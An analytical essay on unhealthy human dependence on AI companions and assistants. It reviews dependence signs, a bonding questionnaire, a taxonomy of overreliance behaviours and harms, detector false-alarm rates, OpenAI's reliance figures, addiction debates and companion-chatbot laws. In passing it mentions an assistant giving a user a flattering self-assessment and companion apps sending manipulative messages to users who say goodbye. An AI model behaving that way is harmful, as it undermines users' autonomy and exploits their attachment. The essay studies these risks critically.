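One sign of unhealthy dependence is displacement, where AI use replaces human contact, as when someone who used to ring a sister now opens an app instead. The average effect in year-long surveys was tiny, so a researcher would need to look at individuals. The sign also gives false alarms. Someone who sees less of a bullying partner after talking things over with a chatbot has lost human contact but may be much better off. The disabled man clearly doesn't show this sign, because his companion has led to more contact with friends.

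Impairment of daily life is the sign closest to clinical practice. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* uses "dependence" only for impaired control or functional harm, and treats frequent or personally important use as engagement. Under that definition, the boy's use counts as dependence but the disabled man's does not.

It is hard to tell what caused the impairment. The boy may be awake because other pupils are bullying him, and the chatbot may be the only company he has at that hour. His parents could ask what he has been telling it, then have the whole family charge their phones in the kitchen overnight for two weeks. If he sleeps, the chatbot was probably keeping him up, but if he still lies awake and miserable, it was not the main problem. Impairment also appears late, so a test based on it can identify dependence only after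 the harm has begun.

### Judgement, and what the user would say on reflection

The clerk's life shows no obvious damage, but she may be losing the ability to make up her own mind. Asking often doesn't prove this, since new employees ask about everything and someone with a failing memory is sensible to check each appointment. Better signs are what she can do when the assistant is unavailable and whether she can tell when it is wrong. She could find out by writing down her own answer before she asks. She is taking advice if she has an answer and often keeps it, but if she can't produce one about a lunch invitation, she has lost an ability she probably wants back.

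The last test is whether the user would endorse the reliance on reflection. The disabled man passes because he can explain what he gets from his companion, while people who wish they could stop do not. But someone may disown a harmless habit because friends laugh at it. Reflection can also fail for the same reason as judgement. If the clerk asks her assistant whether she relies on it too much, she may get a flattering answer and adopt it as her own. Her view would be more reliable after a week without the assistant, a talk with someone who knows her, and an explanation of how the provider makes money.

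| Sign | Disabled man | Clerk | Boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hours of use | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Distress at loss | Probably | Only if it goes offline | Probably |
| Wanting without liking | No | Possibly | Unknown |
| Displaced people | No, he sees friends more | Perhaps colleagues she used to ask | Unknown |
| Impaired daily life | No | Not visibly | Yes |
| Lost judgement | No | Yes | Unknown |
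| Would reject it on reflection | No | Unclear until she tries a break | Unclear; hiding it is a weak hint |

No single sign classifies all three cases correctly. Checking for either impaired life or lost judgement works best, since the boy shows one, the clerk shows the other and the disabled man shows neither. Long hours and distress are good reasons to ask someone how things are going, but they are weak evidence that the person needs help.

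### A scale for the strength of a bond

Psychologists have begun to build questionnaires for these relationships. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) started from interviews with 52 Chinese adults who had emotional relationships with an AI. One question was how they would feel if their whole chat history disappeared and the AI no longer remembered them. The researchers turned their answers into statements and tested these on 673 Chinese users.

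The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5, in four groups of five. The first group covers emotional realism, the sense that the AI's care is genuine. The second covers separation anxiety, or distress at losing the AI. The third covers emotional investment, which means confiding in the AI and comforting it, and the fourth covers romantic intimacy, such as flirtation and virtual proposals.

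People who saw their AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 on the HAABI, those who saw it as a confidant 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative 4.17. Some of that gap is automatic, because anyone who calls an AI a friend will tend to agree with statements about friendship. The correlations with use are more informative. HAABI scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of conversations that were emotional, and only 0.27 with daily time. This means they shared about 19% of their variation with the first measure and 7% with the second, so daily time is a poor substitute for asking people about their bond with the AI.

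The HAABI measures closeness, so the disabled man and the sleepless boy could get the same score. It has no score above which a bond counts as unhealthy, and Chen and colleagues describe it as neutral on whether such bonds are good for people. High scorers also reported more meaning and optimism after talking to their AI (a correlation of 0.53), though users who are fond of their AI might say this whether or not it was true. The sample was young and well educated, with an average age of 23, so older or more isolated users might answer differently.

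Other scales are meant to measure dependence, with mixed success. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers adapted many of them from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Scales with questions about craving or withdrawal may not distinguish emotional dependence from functional dependence. For example, a programmer on a deadline and a man in love with his AI companion could both report feeling uneasy when the AI is down.

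### Separating reliance from harm

A questionnaire depends on what people notice and admit. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues looked for signs in conversations instead. Their taxonomy defines emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes "increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive, or autonomy-reducing". It lists 14 behaviours that may indicate this and, separately, 35 harms. A harm counts only if it is linked to the AI, so an unhappy childhood that someone describes to a chatbot does not count.

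The researchers applied the taxonomy to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. Three to five people independently labelled each conversation and then settled their disagreements.

| What the user did | Conversations, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treated the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Shared private life | 35 |
| Trusted its personal advice | 22 |
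| Depended on it for comfort | 16 |
| Let it settle emotional questions | 13 |
| Said only the AI could meet a need | 5 |
| Saw no need to talk to others | 5 |
| Returned compulsively | 1 |

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations, while harm appeared in 10.5%. The 63.2% is not the share of users who rely too much, since the researchers say that no single behaviour establishes dependence. One person, for example, was counted as treating the AI as a companion after asking about its "life as a spy". At least 60 of the 72 conversations with such a behaviour contained no visible harm. Five conversations contained about 61% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

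The category of harm is also loose, and only 12 conversations contained any. In one, a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked for his name. The useless reply distressed him, but it could have done so even if he didn't rely on the app. Another was a short, failed attempt at small talk with a character called Sarah. The list of harms also includes "dependency" and "attachment", although the researchers say attachment isn't harmful in itself. Their finding that dependence on the AI for comfort often occurs alongside the harm of dependency is therefore partly true by definition.

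Among users whose files had timestamps, half of the chat histories covered about two and a half hours or less, which is far too little to show reliance growing. The study can't show that the behaviours caused the harms, or that they came first. Its main contribution is to list behaviours and harms separately, so that later studies can test which behaviours lead to harm.

### What a detector would do to millions of users

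Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether open language models could find the behaviours automatically. At least one set-up met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14, and the models were especially good at spotting users who let the AI settle emotional questions. They failed completely on the two rarest behaviours, seeing no need for other people and returning compulsively, which are also the closest to displacement and loss of control. A company could track compulsive returning better from login times than from text.

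A detector that does well in such a test may do badly in use, because the test made the behaviours common. One message in five was a real example. The share of alarms that are correct is

correct alarms = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is how common the behaviour is, *r* is the share of real cases the detector finds, and *f* is the share of other cases it wrongly flags. Take an invented detector with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. When one case in five is real, 82% of its alarms are correct. When 15 in 10,000 are real, under 3% are, and about 37 people get a false alarm for each correct one.

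False alarms matter because intervening can do harm. If an app told the disabled man that he was too attached and cut his sessions short, it would damage something that works. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose graduated responses, with more evidence required for stronger measures. An assistant could ask the clerk for her own view before giving a recommendation, which would do her little harm if the detector were wrong. Restricting access or alerting a third party should never rest on a detector alone. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that detecting dependence means monitoring people's most intimate conversations, and that a company could use the results to keep people engaged.

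### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI is concerned about users becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first large-scale estimate of emotional attachment to a general assistant. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

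These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, so 0.15% would be 750,000 people. The figure is hard to interpret because the definition requires harm to the user's life, while the estimate counts signs of attachment. Some of those people may be doing well, and others may have lost sleep or friends without mentioning it to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that events this rare are difficult to measure and that its estimates could change substantially.

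In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model to encourage contact with other people. In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies on emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real use. On difficult test conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o. Clinicians who rated replies across OpenAI's mental health tests agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so even experts often disagree.

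OpenAI now tests new models for emotional reliance before release. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains that the test checks that the model doesn't produce content forbidden by OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. Scores have gone down as well as up. *GPT-5.2* reports an improvement after lower results for GPT-5.1. *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) describes a test in which simulated users pressed the model over long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the policy on reliance in 96.1% of its messages, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced.

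OpenAI describes the two models as largely comparable on this test, and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new one on real users. But small differences per message can add up over a conversation. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in 20 messages would be about 20% for the older model (1 − 0.989²⁰) and about 55% for the newer one (1 − 0.961²⁰). The real gap is likely to be smaller because failures probably cluster in certain conversations. The test conversations were also deliberately difficult.

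OpenAI is stricter with teenagers, training ChatGPT not to engage in romantic role-play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on the teen test for reliance, about the same as earlier models. But two months later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

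OpenAI's scores all measure what the model says, not whether anyone became less dependent. A boy could get a fully compliant reply about the value of friends at four in the morning and still not go to sleep. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes measures that act outside the conversation, such as safety notifications to parents and a planned feature that would notify someone when a user may need more support.

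### Whether it is an addiction

The review that Dolan describes, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026, found too little evidence of addiction or true attachment, though some researchers would call the boy addicted. Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led the review, which examined what 12 studies from 2010 to 2025 had measured. The researchers distinguished physical robots from software, and attachment from liking. They counted relying on a chatbot for reassurance as problematic use only if people lost control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities or continued despite conflict and harm.

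In one survey of students who used Replika, about 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate support from the app. These findings don't show whether any of the students had tried to stop using it and failed. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", out of concern that loose criteria label ordinary habits as disorders.

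The records of the review's original literature search did not survive, so the authors had to reconstruct it, and they don't claim that their set of studies is complete. The review also stops in 2025. It found no proof of addiction in 12 studies, but few of them were designed to look for it, so this is weak evidence that nobody is addicted.

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study that compared online posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some users couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or said it had hurt their work, studies or relationships. One reported chest pain when not chatting. People who post about such trouble are unusual, so the posts show that severe cases exist, but not how common they are.

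*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* suggests that users' grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role-play resembled withdrawal, even if a clinician could not diagnose it. This is weaker evidence of dependence than the reports of failed attempts to quit, because people also feel grief and anger when a friend leaves.

Still, a habit can cause harm before it is a recognized disorder. Gamblers lost their homes long before psychiatrists first listed pathological gambling in 1980. A diagnostic label affects which treatments researchers test and what insurers pay for, and a premature one could lead a clinician to treat the chatbot habit and overlook depression. But people can help the boy sleep without first deciding whether his chatbot use is a disorder.

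### Where companies and their researchers draw the line

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a companion to the same group's work on trust, uses benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care to judge whether a user's relationship with an AI assistant is appropriate. The risks it discusses include limits on the user's growth, exploitation of emotional dependence, and reliance on a product whose maker is not adequately committed to the user's needs.

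A user can be healthy in a relationship that is still inappropriate, and this approach identifies such cases where the seven signs don't. The disabled man passes every test that matters. But if his provider could close the app next week without helping him find a replacement, it has let him build part of his life on something it hasn't promised to maintain. The provider would be at fault, and telling him to use the app less would be the wrong remedy.

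In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic judges reliance mainly by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can therefore write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it and also help them find support elsewhere. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

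The approach gives latitude to adults who know what they want. Its weakness is that Claude has to guess what a person would think on reflection, usually from one side of a conversation. Claude can't easily tell that the clerk's request for help with an email is her fortieth that day unless it remembers the earlier ones.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts more weight on users' real-world relationships, and the October 2025 changes made explicit that a model should support and respect them. This would help the boy if he mentioned his friends or his lack of them. It would do less for the clerk, who has colleagues and a sister but still can't decide what to have for lunch. Both companies' standards also leave each company to judge its own product.

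### What the laws require

Lawmakers have mostly chosen duties that are easier to check than anyone's state of mind.

| Rules | Reminders | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026 | Users known to be minors, every three hours: take a break, and this is not a human | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm; limits on sexual content for minors |
| New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025 | All users, at the start and every three hours: this is not a human | A protocol to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
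| China's draft rules of December 2025 | All users, after two hours of continuous use: take a break | Assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene in serious cases, and let people leave freely |

California also requires a notice to adults if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

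Neither American law defines unhealthy dependence. Both focus on suicide, where the harm is clear, and on making sure people know they are talking to an AI. This avoids labelling the disabled man as unhealthily dependent, but it also leaves out the clerk. New York's definition of a companion includes remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A general assistant with a good memory could come close to meeting that definition even if nobody sold it as a companion.

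The Chinese draft goes much further. It would forbid providers from making it a design goal to replace human contact or induce dependence, and it would require a guardian's consent before a minor uses an emotional companion. Its ban on obstructing users who want to leave would cover the manipulative messages some companion apps send when users say goodbye. But the draft would also require providers to assess users' dependence, which would take something like the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested, with the same false alarms and surveillance. A government that can demand this information might also use it for other purposes.

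### Whether reminders work

Reminders are the most common remedy in these rules, but there is little evidence that they help much, and there are reasons to doubt it. In 2025, OpenAI added prompts to take breaks during long sessions, but it reported results for the model's replies, not for the prompts.

One problem with three-hour reminders is their timing. The clerk's questions never last that long, and the boy could talk from eleven until half past one, stop for a snack and continue until four without triggering a reminder. Most of the donated histories with timestamps were also too short to trigger one. A reminder based on the time of night would suit the boy better than one based on session length.

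The message may also tell people what they already know. Many of the users Chen and colleagues interviewed understood that their AI was a program and still felt that its care was real. In the experiments on flattery, an AI label did not significantly change how much advice swayed people. A reminder can correct a mistaken belief about what the chatbot is, but most attachment doesn't seem to depend on that belief.

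Reminding some people that their AI confidant is not human could hurt them. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study said she was sad to be talking to an AI because it felt as if she had no one else. The reminder would repeat what already pains her and offer her no help. If she does have someone to call, suggesting that person might be kinder.

Providers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning adult users to receive a notice that the chatbot is not human, a prompt to take a break, a suggestion to contact a particular friend, or only what the law requires. After three months they could ask about sleep and time with other people, since less time on the chatbot would not show that anyone was better off. They should report results separately for people who live alone, because an average could hide that a reminder helps the boy get to bed but makes the disabled man feel foolish for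 having a companion.
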